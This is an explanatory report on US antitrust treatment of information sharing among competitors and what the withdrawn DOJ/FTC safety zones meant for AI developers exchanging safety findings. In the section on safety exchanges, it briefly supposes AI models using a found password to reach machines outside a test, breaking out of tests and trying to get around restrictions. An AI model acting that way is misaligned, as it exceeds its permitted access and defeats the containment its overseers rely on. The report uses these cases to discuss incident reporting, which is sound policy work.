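# The 2023 withdrawal of US antitrust guidance on information sharing, and what it means for safety exchanges between rival AI developers

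## How US antitrust law treats competitors that share information

In 2023 the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew policy statements on health care. The statements had described when hospitals and doctors could exchange price and cost information with rivals without expecting a government lawsuit. Companies far outside health care had also come to rely on them, as the law firm Foley & Lardner noted in *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements That Defined Limited Safe Harbor for Information Sharing* (2023). That same year, the largest artificial intelligence developers began to organize their own exchanges about the dangers of their models and ways to reduce them.

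AI developers compete for customers, researchers and investment, so antitrust law applies to what they tell one another. Some lawyers and policy researchers think developers need legal protection before they can share safety information freely. Others say existing law already allows it, and a third group worries more about what a few dominant companies might do with regular private contact. The disagreement is about how courts treat an *information exchange*, in which competitors share business information directly or through a third party.

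### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 (*15 USC 1*) makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A firm acting alone cannot violate Section 1, because a contract or conspiracy requires at least two parties. Courts do not apply the word "every" literally, because almost any business contract restrains trade a little. For example, a factory that promises its output to one buyer cannot sell the same goods to another. The Supreme Court has held since 1911 that Section 1 covers only unreasonable restraints.

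Judges treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals as illegal without asking whether they are reasonable or requiring proof of their effects. This *per se rule* covers price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets, and the FTC warns businesses that the law allows no defense or justification for them. Justice Thurgood Marshall explained the reasoning in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). He wrote that per se rules are always somewhat arbitrary, and make sense only where a type of agreement is so harmful, and so costly to examine case by case, that the occasional harmless example is not worth looking for. Good intentions do not help the defendants. In a 1940 case, oil companies defended a scheme to buy up surplus gasoline as a cure for ruinous price cutting, and the Court refused to consider whether the resulting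 prices were fair.

Other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*, under which courts weigh an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement has harmed competition in some market or probably will. The defendants can then point to benefits, such as lower prices or better products, and the plaintiff can reply that less harmful means could have achieved the same benefits. These cases need a lot of economic evidence, and lawyers find the results hard to predict.

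The choice of rule also determines whether anyone risks prison. By statute, every violation of Section 1 is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to ten years in prison for an individual. But the U.S. Department of Justice reserves criminal prosecution for per se offenses, according to *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors.

### Two ways for an exchange to be illegal

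In *Todd v. Exxon Corp* (2001), Judge Sonia Sotomayor of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, separated two claims that a plaintiff can bring against firms that share information.

One claim against an exchange is that it serves a price-fixing conspiracy. If two manufacturers agree on a price and then send each other their invoices to check that neither is charging less, the exchange is part of the price fixing, and the per se rule covers the whole arrangement. An exchange can also help prove a conspiracy when there is no direct evidence of one. Rivals often charge similar prices for innocent reasons, so similar prices alone prove little. If the rivals were also sending each other their price lists, a court may infer that they had agreed on prices.

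The other claim does not require an agreement on prices. The exchange of information is itself the violation if it harms competition enough to fail the rule of reason. An exchange can harm competition by discouraging price cuts. A seller profits from a cut if it wins customers before rivals respond. If rivals will hear of the cut within days and match it, the seller gains few customers and earns less on each sale, so it will probably leave its price where it is. Every other seller reasons the same way, and prices stay up although nobody has promised anything.

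Sharing information can also increase competition. A seller who learns that rivals charge less may cut its own price, and a newcomer can plan better if it knows what the market pays. For most of the twentieth century, the Supreme Court wavered between viewing these exchanges as harmful and viewing them as helpful to competition. It condemned a lumber trade association's exchange in 1921, in *American Column & Lumber*, but approved a flooring association's exchange in 1925. It did not settle until the 1970s that exchanging prices is not a per se violation, so a court has to look at the particular market and the particular information.

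### The two factors in *Gypsum*

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the method for telling harmful exchanges of information from harmless ones in a footnote to *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978). The government had brought criminal charges against makers of gypsum board, the material of most interior walls in the United States, who phoned one another to ask what price a rival was currently offering a specific customer. The Court wrote that exchanges of price data do not always harm competition and can even make markets more competitive. It named two main factors to consider, "the structure of the industry involved and the nature of the information exchanged".

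When judges examine an industry's structure, they ask how easily the firms could coordinate without an explicit agreement. Concentration matters most, since five sellers can watch one another more easily than fifty. Judges also ask whether the products are fungible, meaning that a buyer could swap one firm's product for another's. If they are, the firms have little besides price to compare, so a departure from the going rate is easy to spot. Finally, judges ask whether demand is inelastic, meaning that customers buy about the same amount whatever the price. If it is, a general price cut brings the industry few extra sales, so every firm has a reason to avoid one.

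Courts judge the nature of the information largely by its age and detail. Sharing current prices is riskier than sharing old ones, and sharing future prices is riskier still, because rivals can act on them before customers do. An industry average reveals less than a named company's figure. Courts also consider whether outsiders can see the data. If buyers can read the same price report as sellers, they can use it to bargain, and judges are more willing to approve the exchange. Antitrust lawyers use the term *competitively sensitive information* for prices, costs, output, plans, release dates and anything else that could help rivals compete less.

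### Cardboard boxes and oil company salaries

In the *Container* case of 1969, nine years before the *Gypsum* footnote, the Supreme Court was already considering the structure of the industry and the nature of the information exchanged. The defendants were 18 of the 51 cardboard box makers in the southeastern United States, and they accounted for about 90 percent of the region's shipments. When one of them wanted to know what a rival had most recently charged or quoted a certain customer, it asked, and the rival usually answered, expecting the same favor later. These exchanges were irregular, no firm committed to keep to a price, and a firm could often have found the figure in its own records or asked the customer. The Court still found an agreement, because a firm that asked for prices was affirming that it would supply its own in return.

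Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote for the majority, then noted that a few sellers dominated the market, that boxes made to the same specification were practically identical, and that customers ordered only for their immediate needs. The information exchanged was very recent and specific. Douglas concluded that the exchange had stabilized prices and was therefore illegal, even though prices had been falling throughout the period and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51. In his view, firms that slow the fall of a price interfere with the market just as much as firms that raise it.

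The justices disagreed about how much of this the government had proved. Justice Abe Fortas joined the majority but wrote separately that the probability of harm was not enough, and he relied on evidence from the trial record that the exchanges had affected prices. A firm that learned a rival's price quoted substantially the same price in most instances, and prices had dropped sharply at times when some defendants stopped exchanging them. Marshall and two colleagues dissented. A new producer needed only $50,000 to $75,000 to enter the business, and Marshall thought it just as likely that the smaller and newer sellers would use what they learned to undercut the others. His objection has some force against the majority opinion, which rests mainly on inference from the structure of the market, but less against Fortas. After the case returned to the trial court, the judgment in *United States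 v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (U.S. District Court, M.D. North Carolina, 1970) barred the firms from exchanging prices on specific sales to identified customers if the purpose or effect was to stabilize prices.

In *Todd v. Exxon*, Roberta Todd sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies on behalf of herself and other current and former Exxon employees. The companies took in 80 to 90 percent of the industry's revenue and employed about the same share of its workers. Todd alleged that they shared detailed pay data on their nonunion managers, professionals and technical staff, and used it to hold salaries down. The companies were acting as buyers of labor, and Sotomayor held that employers can be sued for coordinating to push pay down, just as sellers can for coordinating to push prices up.

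Todd described an exchange far more elaborate than the box makers' requests. The companies matched their jobs to benchmark positions at Chevron and agreed on percentage adjustments where the duties differed. The consulting firm Towers Perrin compiled the answers and sent them back. One survey covered the salaries the companies were actually paying and was updated several times a year, and a participant could get figures for as few as three competitors at a time. Personnel staff from the companies also met at least three times a year and discussed current and future salary budgets company by company.

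The trial judge had dismissed the complaint, partly because he did not think 14 companies made a concentrated market and partly because he considered the jobs of lawyers, accountants and engineers too different to compare. Sotomayor disagreed on both points. The Supreme Court had found the box makers' market concentrated enough, though there were 18 of them. She was not surprised that exchange cases involve fairly large groups, since a very small number of firms may be able to coordinate without such elaborate surveys. The companies had also worked hard to make the different jobs comparable, and she inferred from this that they could use the data to coordinate.

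Every feature of the information counted against the companies. It was current and partly about the future. The consultant's averages gave little protection when a company could order data on three rivals. The companies kept the figures from their employees, who might have used them to ask for raises, and according to Todd they assured one another that they would use the data in setting pay. She estimated the cost to Exxon's staff at $20 million a year. The appeals court reinstated her complaint and sent the case back to the trial court for evidence. It did not find that the companies had broken the law, because at that stage a court has to take the plaintiff's allegations as true. *Todd* is therefore a better guide to which claims a plaintiff can bring than to who would win. Sotomayor also wrote that even defendants with substantial market power escape liability unless the exchange has features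 that suggest harm to competition.

### Who can sue

The DOJ, the FTC and private parties who claim economic injury from a violation can all enforce the antitrust laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *General Overview of United States Antitrust Law* (2001). States can also bring federal antitrust suits and have their own antitrust laws, according to vLex's *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals*. A private plaintiff who wins collects treble damages (three times the loss) and attorneys' fees, and can ask for an order against future violations. The prospect of treble damages and legal defense costs often deters firms far more than criminal penalties do, according to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*.

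This limits what the agencies can offer. The withdrawn statements had set out *safety zones*, conditions under which the agencies would normally not sue. Doha Mekki, then the second-ranking official in the DOJ's Antitrust Division, announced the department's withdrawal in her *Remarks at GCR Live* (2023). She called such guideposts non-binding and described the zones as a use of prosecutorial discretion. A prosecutor's discretion covers only the prosecutor's own cases. The safety zone for exchanges of pay data was in force when the appeals court decided *Todd*, but Todd could have pressed her claim even if the oil companies had met all its conditions. A judge might have found the agencies' reasoning persuasive but had no duty to follow it.

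A *statutory exemption* is an act of Congress that takes defined conduct outside antitrust liability. It binds the courts, so it protects firms from private plaintiffs as well as from the agencies, and Congress can write it to cover suits under state law too. It also lasts longer than a safety zone, because only Congress can repeal it, while the agencies can drop a safety zone by announcement. Writers on AI policy often use *safe harbor* for either kind of protection, although a developer with a safety zone would still risk a treble-damages suit and a developer with an exemption mostly would not. Withdrawing a safety zone therefore removes less protection than it may seem to. Foley & Lardner pointed out that, after the DOJ's announcement, exchanging sensitive information without an agreement on prices was still not a per se violation, and a plaintiff still had to prove harm under the rule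 of reason.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in 2023, and Jonathan Kanter, who headed the DOJ's Antitrust Division, took a broader view of antitrust than most of their predecessors. Both belonged to the *neo-Brandeisian* movement, named after Louis Brandeis, a campaigner against monopolies who sat on the Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. Since the late 1970s, judges and enforcers had mostly asked whether a merger or an agreement would raise prices or reduce output. Neo-Brandeisians think this test is too narrow and want antitrust law to disperse private economic power as well, because a company that dominates its market can also dominate its workers, its suppliers and the politicians who are supposed to regulate it.

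### What AI developers might share

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a range of ways competing AI developers could cooperate on safety, including pooling computing power and jointly developing models. The debate over antitrust protection has centered more narrowly on competing developers sharing safety research, incident reports or evaluation results, which this report calls *safety exchanges*.

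Safety research covers methods for making models behave as their developers intend and for detecting when they do not. For example, a developer might find that removing certain chemistry papers from the training data keeps a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and then show a rival how to select those papers.

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong or nearly did. For example, a model that can operate a computer might find a password during a test and use it to reach a machine outside the test. The developer would then tell its competitors what happened, how its engineers noticed and what they changed, so that the others could look for the same fault. Felstead expects such reports to keep developers from repeating one another's mistakes.

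Evaluation results are the findings of tests for dangerous abilities or unwanted behavior. A developer might run its own deception test on a rival's model and share the scores, or two developers might compare their models' scores on the same test of breaking into computer networks. If a model is not yet on the market, a competitor may also learn something from the results about what will be released and when.

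A *pacing agreement* is an agreement between developers to slow or delay the training or release of more capable models. For example, four companies might agree not to train a larger model until all four can protect their existing models from theft. Felstead's list includes one version, a pause that takes effect when a model crosses a safety threshold. Unlike a safety exchange, a pacing agreement requires the parties to limit what they make or sell. They would probably still need to exchange information, since each would want to know whether the others were complying.

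## What the two agencies withdrew, and why

In February 2023, the DOJ withdrew three statements, dated 1993, 1996 and 2011. They mostly covered hospital mergers, shared equipment and networks of doctors. Companies outside health care cared about one short part, on surveys of prices and pay.

### The health-care statements

In 1993 the Clinton administration was trying to overhaul health care, and it wanted hospitals to save money by working together. Anne Bingaman, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in the department's *Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements Issued for Health Care Industry* (1993) that many had put off such plans because they did not know what antitrust law allowed. That September the DOJ and the FTC issued six statements with safety zones. Two hospitals could merge without expecting a challenge if one of them had fewer than 100 beds and fewer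 than 40 patients on an average day. Hospitals could buy drugs or laundry services together if the group made less than 35 percent of all purchases of the product and the product's cost was less than 20 percent of each member's revenue. Doctors could jointly give insurers medical data and suggest standards of treatment, as long as they left out fees and did not threaten a boycott.

The agencies replaced the six statements with nine in 1994, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana (1999). In August 1996 they rewrote the two statements on networks of doctors and hospitals. The FTC explained soon afterwards that this was partly to clarify when the members of a network commit per se price fixing. The resulting edition, the Justice Department and FTC's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996), stayed in force until 2023.

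The 2011 statement covered a new Medicare program that lets groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of the money they save the government. Members of a group often compete with one another. The agencies promised to judge groups in the program under the rule of reason. They also offered a safety zone to groups in which the members offering the same service together provided no more than 30 percent of it in their local area.

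### The safety zone for surveys

The part on surveys was the sixth of the nine statements. In the Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy*, the agencies wrote that they would not challenge a written survey of prices for health-care services, or of the pay and benefits of health-care staff, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if it met these conditions:

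- A third party, such as a trade association, a consultant, a university or a government agency, managed the survey.
- The data that participants supplied were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic in the report.
- No provider's data made up more than 25 percent of a statistic, by weight.
- The report combined the data enough that no reader could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

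For example, suppose a university surveys nurses' pay in two cities with six hospitals each. In June, it asks each hospital what it paid its nurses in January. It then publishes one average for each city, weighted by the number of nurses each hospital employs.

| Hospital | Nurses in the first city | Share of the average | Nurses in the second city | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20% | 400 | 40% |
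| B | 200 | 20% | 150 | 15% |
| C | 180 | 18% | 150 | 15% |
| D | 160 | 16% | 120 | 12% |
| E | 140 | 14% | 100 | 10% |
| F | 120 | 12% | 80 | 8% |

The survey of the first city passes, but the survey of the second fails because Hospital A supplies 40 percent of the average. If A raises pay by $2 an hour, the average rises by 80 cents, and the other hospitals can guess where the raise came from. The university could solve the problem by leaving A out, since the two largest of the five remaining hospitals would each supply 150 of 600 nurses, exactly the 25 percent limit. The minimum of five contributors applied to every statistic, so even the report on the first city would fail if it gave a separate average for operating-room nurses and only four of the hospitals employed any.

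A survey outside the safety zone was not necessarily illegal. The agencies would judge it much as a court does under the rule of reason, though they warned that they were very likely to consider an exchange of future prices or pay anticompetitive. A provider who was unsure could ask them for an opinion and expect an answer within 90 days. The Justice Department noted in a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that the agencies could still challenge conduct inside a safety zone.

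The zone limited the weight of any one provider's data in a statistic, but it set no limit on the contributors' combined share of the market. Five hospitals of equal size that owned every bed in a city could have met all the conditions. The conditions dealt almost entirely with one *Gypsum* factor, the nature of the information, and hardly at all with the other, the structure of the industry.

### Reliance outside health care

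The agencies had published no comparable numbers for other industries. A trade association that wanted to survey engineers' salaries or the cost of making cement could follow the health-care conditions and reasonably hope for the same treatment from the government. Many companies and associations relied on the safety zones to design their data analytics, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

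The agencies had encouraged this. In December 2014 the FTC published general advice for businesses on exchanging information with competitors, and pointed them to the health-care safety zone. In October 2016 the two agencies issued antitrust guidance for human resources staff in every industry. They wrote that an exchange of pay data may be lawful if a neutral third party manages it, the information is relatively old, and the report combines enough sources to hide each one. These conditions were the same as the health-care ones, except that they gave no numbers. A lawyer asked what "relatively old" meant would probably have said "more than three months", based on the 1996 statement.

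### Mekki's case against the conditions

Mekki announced the DOJ's decision on February 2, 2023, at a conference of competition lawyers in Miami. The department formally withdrew the statements the next day, calling them overly permissive about information sharing. Mekki said the safety zones dated from a time when companies shared information in manila envelopes and by fax. She complained that companies had misread the zones and applied them to industries the agencies had never considered, a criticism that was a little unfair given the 2014 advice. She also said that troubling exchanges could meet many or even all of the zones' conditions.

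She did not think a third-party manager made an exchange safe. Competitors can learn the same things from a consultant as from one another, and she believed data firms sometimes make the harm worse. In July 2022, three poultry processors had settled DOJ claims that they had long exchanged information about wages and benefits. The settlement also covered a data consulting firm and its president, and would ban both from the industry.

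Mekki used the same case to argue that having many participants is no protection, since the DOJ alleged that at least 15 processors had taken part over the years. She also cited a set of 2018 lawsuits about television advertising, which involved more than twelve owners of broadcast stations. According to the DOJ, stations had told one another how their current bookings compared with the previous year's, so each could judge how badly a rival needed to sell its remaining slots. Mekki argued that a minimum of five contributors guarantees little, especially if together they hold a large share of the market.

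Mekki argued against the three-month rule because machine learning and pricing software have made old data more valuable. A program trained on several years of a rival's prices might learn how that rival responds to a holiday or a competitor's discount, and predict what the rival will charge next week. Data from last spring could be almost as useful for this as data from yesterday. Mekki thought software could also infer a competitor's strategy from averages. In *Todd*, the court had already given little weight to averaging that the oil companies could reverse. She made no separate argument about the 25 percent limit.

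Her point about old data is her strongest, because it undermines the reason for the three-month rule. Her cases are weaker evidence, because they show that exchanges among a dozen or more firms can be harmful, but she did not claim that either exchange had met every condition. The television stations shared current information, so they would have failed the three-month rule, and the DOJ could sue over an exchange like theirs with the safety zone still in place. The agencies could also have narrowed the zone by requiring older data, limiting the contributors' combined market share or restricting it to health care.

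Mekki said that the DOJ had no immediate plans to replace the statements and that companies could find guidance in its recent enforcement actions. Critics replied that a withdrawal without a replacement left firms unsure what was allowed. Companies can learn from a lawsuit what the government objects to, but not what it will tolerate. ArentFox Schiff wrote that by the end of 2024 businesses had no official guidance on safe harbors, only "the murkier background of a century of antitrust cases".

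The FTC withdrew the 1996 and 2011 statements five months later, on July 14, 2023, by a 3-0 vote. All three commissioners were Democrats and both Republican seats were vacant, so the vote doesn't show whether the parties agreed.

### Agri Stats and RealPage

That September, the DOJ sued Agri Stats, an Indiana company, over information exchange. Agri Stats collected private data on prices, output and costs directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors. It standardized the data and sent detailed reports back to the processors, but refused to sell the reports to restaurants and grocery stores. The DOJ alleged that this had helped processors raise prices and coordinate output. Six states joined the suit.

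The parties settled in May 2026, days before the trial, and Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* sets out the terms. Agri Stats may report sales data only as aggregates, and it must stop identifying or ranking contributors. Its data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflect production decisions. The company must sell its reports on reasonable terms to any interested buyer in the United States. A monitor will supervise it for seven years, and it will pay the states $350,000. *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (Clough, 2026) reported that a federal court in Minnesota gave final approval in September.

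Several of these terms resemble the conditions Mekki had criticized. A third party may still run the exchange, and the safeguards are still the age and aggregation of the data. For sales data, the minimum age is only about half what the 1996 statement required. The important addition is that buyers get access. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said it was a red flag when companies considered information too sensitive for the wider market but shared it with their closest competitors.

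Some antitrust campaigners thought the DOJ had given up a strong case. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026), the group's lawyer Lee Hepner called the settlement a slap on the wrist for a deeply entrenched cartel. Basel Musharbash, an antitrust lawyer, argued in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* that the settlement legalizes price fixing as long as the big retailers can take part. Agri Stats's president, Eric Scholer, said in AP's *Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case* (2026) that the company's reports had made the chicken industry more efficient. The case never reached trial, so no court decided who was right about prices.

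In 2024, the DOJ sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, for using competing landlords' private data to make those recommendations. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement under which its software will stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data once the data is at least 12 months old. The 1996 statement required only three months, and the longer wait fits Mekki's claim that software can learn more from old data than a person can. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts have also decided legal claims about pricing software based on whether the software pools competitors' private information.

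These settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but lawyers are treating the numbers in them as a guide, much as they once treated the 1996 conditions. The Mondaq article recommends that companies in the meat business check whether the data they share are as old as the data Agri Stats may now report.

### The 2000 guidelines

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which were issued in April 2000 and applied to every industry. They explained how the agencies assessed joint research, production, purchasing and similar projects. The guidelines contained two safety zones, neither of which covered agreements that were illegal per se.

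The general zone protected a collaboration if its members and the collaboration itself together held no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect. In an example from the Justice Department and the FTC, two companies that each hold 6 percent of a market run a joint venture that holds another 3 percent. Their total is 15 percent, so they are inside the zone. If a third company with 6 percent joins, the total rises to 21 percent and they are outside it.

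Joint research had its own safety zone, with no limit on market share. It applied to what the agencies called an innovation market, in which firms compete to develop something new. The agencies would not challenge a research project over its effects on that competition if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialized assets and the incentive to do closely similar work. Members of the project who slowed down would then risk losing to an outsider.

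The guidelines also described how the agencies would judge a project outside both zones. The agencies would ask whether the project was reasonably necessary to achieve a benefit they could verify, and whether the members could have achieved it in a less restrictive way. They would not count any claimed benefit that depended on the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. They would also consider precautions against the spread of competitively sensitive information, such as keeping marketing staff out of a research project or letting only an independent third party see it.

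The agencies said the collaboration guidelines ignored artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms and risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes (Bloomberg Government, *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors*, 2024). Bedoya pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) that the guidelines also relied on several policy statements the agencies had since abandoned, including the 1993 health-care statements. He added that the courts had decided important cases since 2000. The law firm Vinson & Elkins called this debatable in *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Longstanding Competitor Collaborations Guidance*, noting that the agencies had not explained how those cases changed the law.

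The FTC approved the withdrawal by 3-2, with both Republicans opposed. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to the timing. He thought the outgoing commission should leave existing guidance alone because a new president would take office in 40 days. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, also objected that the majority offered no replacement, which left businesses "grasping in the dark". Bedoya answered that the agencies had listed the relevant precedents and invited companies to read them. Holyoak replied that this assumed every business had an antitrust lawyer on call, and that by the same reasoning the FTC would not need to publish guidance about anything. Her argument was stronger, because the DOJ and FTC had written guidelines for companies that could not easily predict the outcome of a case from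 earlier ones.

### The 2026 inquiry

Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in January 2025, but the agencies did not restore the guidelines. In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into whether to write new ones. By then Ferguson's criticism was much sharper. He said in the FTC's announcement that the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance. Assefi said replacing the guidelines was key to giving companies certainty.

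The agencies asked which topics and new technologies needed guidance. They suggested algorithmic pricing, information and data sharing, and cooperation involving labor, but did not list AI safety. The public had until April 24 to comment, and some respondents wanted the agencies to do more than restore the old text. For instance, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) called the research zone narrow and static.

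The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had apparently not published a replacement by mid-November, when the Chamber, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked a panel of experts whether cooperation on AI safety needs clearer guidance. The DOJ is reportedly considering an update that could help AI companies, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

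### Whether the old safety zones covered AI safety exchanges

In July 2023, the same month the FTC withdrew the health-care statements, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit through which members share safety and security information. The survey zone protected surveys of prices and pay in health care, so even if the agencies had kept it, it would not have covered exchanges about, for example, how to detect deception in an AI model. A lawyer could still have argued by analogy, as lawyers in other industries did, that an exchange meeting the zone's conditions was legally safe, but most safety exchanges could not have met those conditions.

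Developers could easily have found a third party to manage an exchange. But the forum's four founders were one short of the minimum of five contributors. Even with more members, one developer might have supplied most of the data. Suppose five developers report how many times their models tried to get around a restriction during testing, and the counts are 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4. The first developer accounts for 60 percent of the total, more than twice the limit.

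Incident reports fit the 1996 conditions worst. If one developer's model breaks out of a test, the others need to know within days which safeguard failed, before their own models do the same. A survey that met those conditions would have given them only combined figures, more than three months later, such as a total of eleven incidents at five unnamed developers. The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats came closest to covering these reports, and they have not withdrawn it.

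Evaluation results could have met the conditions more easily. Five developers of similar size could have given a university their scores on a test of hacking ability, for models released at least four months earlier, and received the average. The average might have shown whether the industry's models were becoming more dangerous, but it would not have shown which rival had found a better safeguard or how that safeguard worked.

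Another part of the health-care guidance was closer to safety research. The agencies had protected doctors who jointly gave insurers medical data and suggested standards of treatment, because they expected this to improve the quality of care. This shows that the agencies had little concern about competitors who worked together on quality and left out prices. AI developers do something similar when they jointly recommend a model-testing method to their customers. But the protection covered information for purchasers, so it would not have applied to a private exchange between developers.

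The 2000 guidelines applied to every industry, so AI developers could have used them directly, and the agencies kept them for more than a year after the forum began. The 20 percent zone would have been little help to the leading developers, whose combined share of the market for advanced models was almost certainly larger. The research zone was more promising. If the forum's four founders had jointly studied how to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, the zone would have covered them only if at least three other organizations had the staff, computing power and motive to do closely similar research. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek might have qualified, but only if the agencies accepted their safety work as a close substitute for the founders' research.

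Each developer that joined such a project would also have reduced the number outside it. Safety research does the most good when every developer has the results, but a joint project that included every capable developer could not have met the condition. The research zone also protected projects only from claims that they harmed competition in research. If engineers had mentioned release dates at project meetings and their companies had then spaced out their launches, the DOJ could still have sued over harm to competition in the sale of finished models.

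The research zone therefore mattered more to AI developers than the survey zone, though it would have protected only some joint research. The advice on projects outside the zones was probably more useful. A lawyer for the forum could have turned it into rules for meetings, such as sending safety engineers without sales staff and keeping release dates off the agenda. These precautions still make sense, because courts consider the same risks under the rule of reason. But since December 2024, the agencies have had no guidelines in effect that commit them to giving credit for such precautions.

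## Brandeis's defense of information sharing, and where his followers depart from it

The neo-Brandeisians Khan and Kanter led the agencies that withdrew the health-care statements. Yet Brandeis himself defended an information exchange that revealed far more than those statements allowed. He did so in his dissent in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the first case in which the Supreme Court ruled on competitors who regularly sent one another business reports.

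### What the hardwood firms reported

The American Hardwood Manufacturers' Association, formed in December 1918, ran a voluntary program called the Open Competition Plan, which 365 of its 400 members joined. These firms operated about 5 percent of the country's hardwood mills and produced about a third of its hardwood. Each firm sent reports to a central office, which compiled them and sent the results to everyone in the plan.

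| Subject | What each firm sent in | What every firm got back |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Daily copies of every order, with the buyer's name | A weekly list of all sales, with prices and buyers |
| Shipments | Daily copies of invoices | A weekly report of each firm's shipments |
| Production | Monthly output, by grade and thickness | A monthly summary of each firm's output |
| Stock | Monthly lumber on hand, sold and unsold | A monthly report of each firm's stock |
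| Price lists | A list each month, and new prices at once | A monthly summary of each firm's prices, and changes at once |

The association employed inspectors to check how members graded their lumber, so that members could compare one another's prices. It could audit a firm's reports, and it dropped any firm that failed to report for twelve days in six months. The sales data were a few days old when members received them, and the production and stock reports covered each firm separately. The plan would therefore have failed the 1996 conditions on the age and aggregation of data.

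As written, the plan covered only past business, but the association also asked members how much they expected to produce in the next two months, whether they planned to shut down a mill and where they thought the market was going. Members discussed the answers at 49 regional meetings in little more than a year. F. R. Gadd, the plan's manager of statistics, added letters in which he analyzed the market and gave advice.

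### Why the majority condemned the plan

Justice John Clarke, writing for six of the nine justices, accepted that the firms had made no definite agreement on prices or output, but he thought they could coordinate without one. Sellers tend to follow their most successful rivals, and these sellers met often and heard constantly about the value of harmony. Anyone who cut prices would expect the others to find out within days. Clarke considered business honor and the fear of exposure more dependable than the fines that older cartels had imposed on their members.

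Clarke relied heavily on the association's files. In May 1919, Gadd sent members a report headed "Stop, Look and Listen", which quoted a trade journal's warning against night shifts and overproduction. At a meeting in Louisiana a week later, one member called it suicidal to run the mills night and day. Another wrote that he had learned from the plan's first report that others were charging more for one oak item, so his firm raised its price by $6 per thousand feet. Prices for common varieties of oak rose by 33 to 296 percent that year. Clarke acknowledged that prices were rising generally and that wet weather may have limited production, but he concluded that the plan had contributed greatly to the increase.

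The firms compared their reports to the market news that newspapers and the government published about other commodities. Clarke, who called the plan "an old evil in a new dress and with a new name", replied that published reports reach buyers as well as sellers, while the firms' reports went only to sellers. He added that newspapers did not employ an expert to urge every seller to act in harmony.

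### Brandeis's dissent

Justice Joseph McKenna joined Brandeis's dissent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed with it and wrote a short dissent of his own, objecting that the ruling kept "mills in the backwoods" ignorant while centralized buyers took advantage of them.

Brandeis began by arguing that in a restraint of trade, "the essence of restraint is power", and that power can come from position alone. Advice from a company that its listeners dare not offend may work as a command. He therefore thought that firms broke the law if they combined to gain a dominant position and the restraint was unreasonable, however good their motives. He saw no such power among the hardwood firms, which each produced, on average, less than 0.1 percent of the country's hardwood. He wrote that nobody claimed they had coerced any producer, dealer or consumer.

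He also found no agreement to limit output or fix prices. High prices had led mills to buy tractors to haul logs out of flooded forests, some mills ran at night, and sales of new machinery had reached record levels. Gadd had asked only for self-restraint in his warnings, and the mills seemed to have ignored him. This is a good answer to Clarke, who quoted many warnings against overproduction but gave little evidence that anyone obeyed them.

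Brandeis was less convincing about prices. He pointed out that mills charged different prices at the same time, but conceded that the plan may have helped them charge more on average. He argued that this did not make the plan illegal, because the illegality of a combination lies "not in its effect upon the price level, but in the coercion thereby effected". Courts have not adopted that test. In *Container*, the box makers lost because their exchange had stabilized prices, although none of them had coerced anyone.

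The justices also disagreed about who could see the reports. Brandeis wrote that the association kept nothing secret from producers, buyers or the public. It filed a copy of every report and market letter with the DOJ and the FTC, opened its district meetings to the public and invited dealers and consumers to take part. Clarke called the meetings only nominally open. The two accounts are compatible if buyers could obtain the reports but, unlike members, did not receive them every week. A furniture maker relying on month-old prices would still have been at a disadvantage when negotiating with a mill that had the latest weekly report.

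Brandeis thought the plan would make competition better informed. The government regularly published figures on grain, cotton, coal and oil, but nobody did so for hardwood. Most mills stood near forests, far from the cities where dealers worked. If the price of oak rose in Chicago, a mill owner in Arkansas might sell too cheaply to a dealer who already knew. Only large lumber companies could afford their own statisticians. The plan gave the smallest member the same facts as the largest, "substituting knowledge for ignorance, rumor, guess and suspicion".

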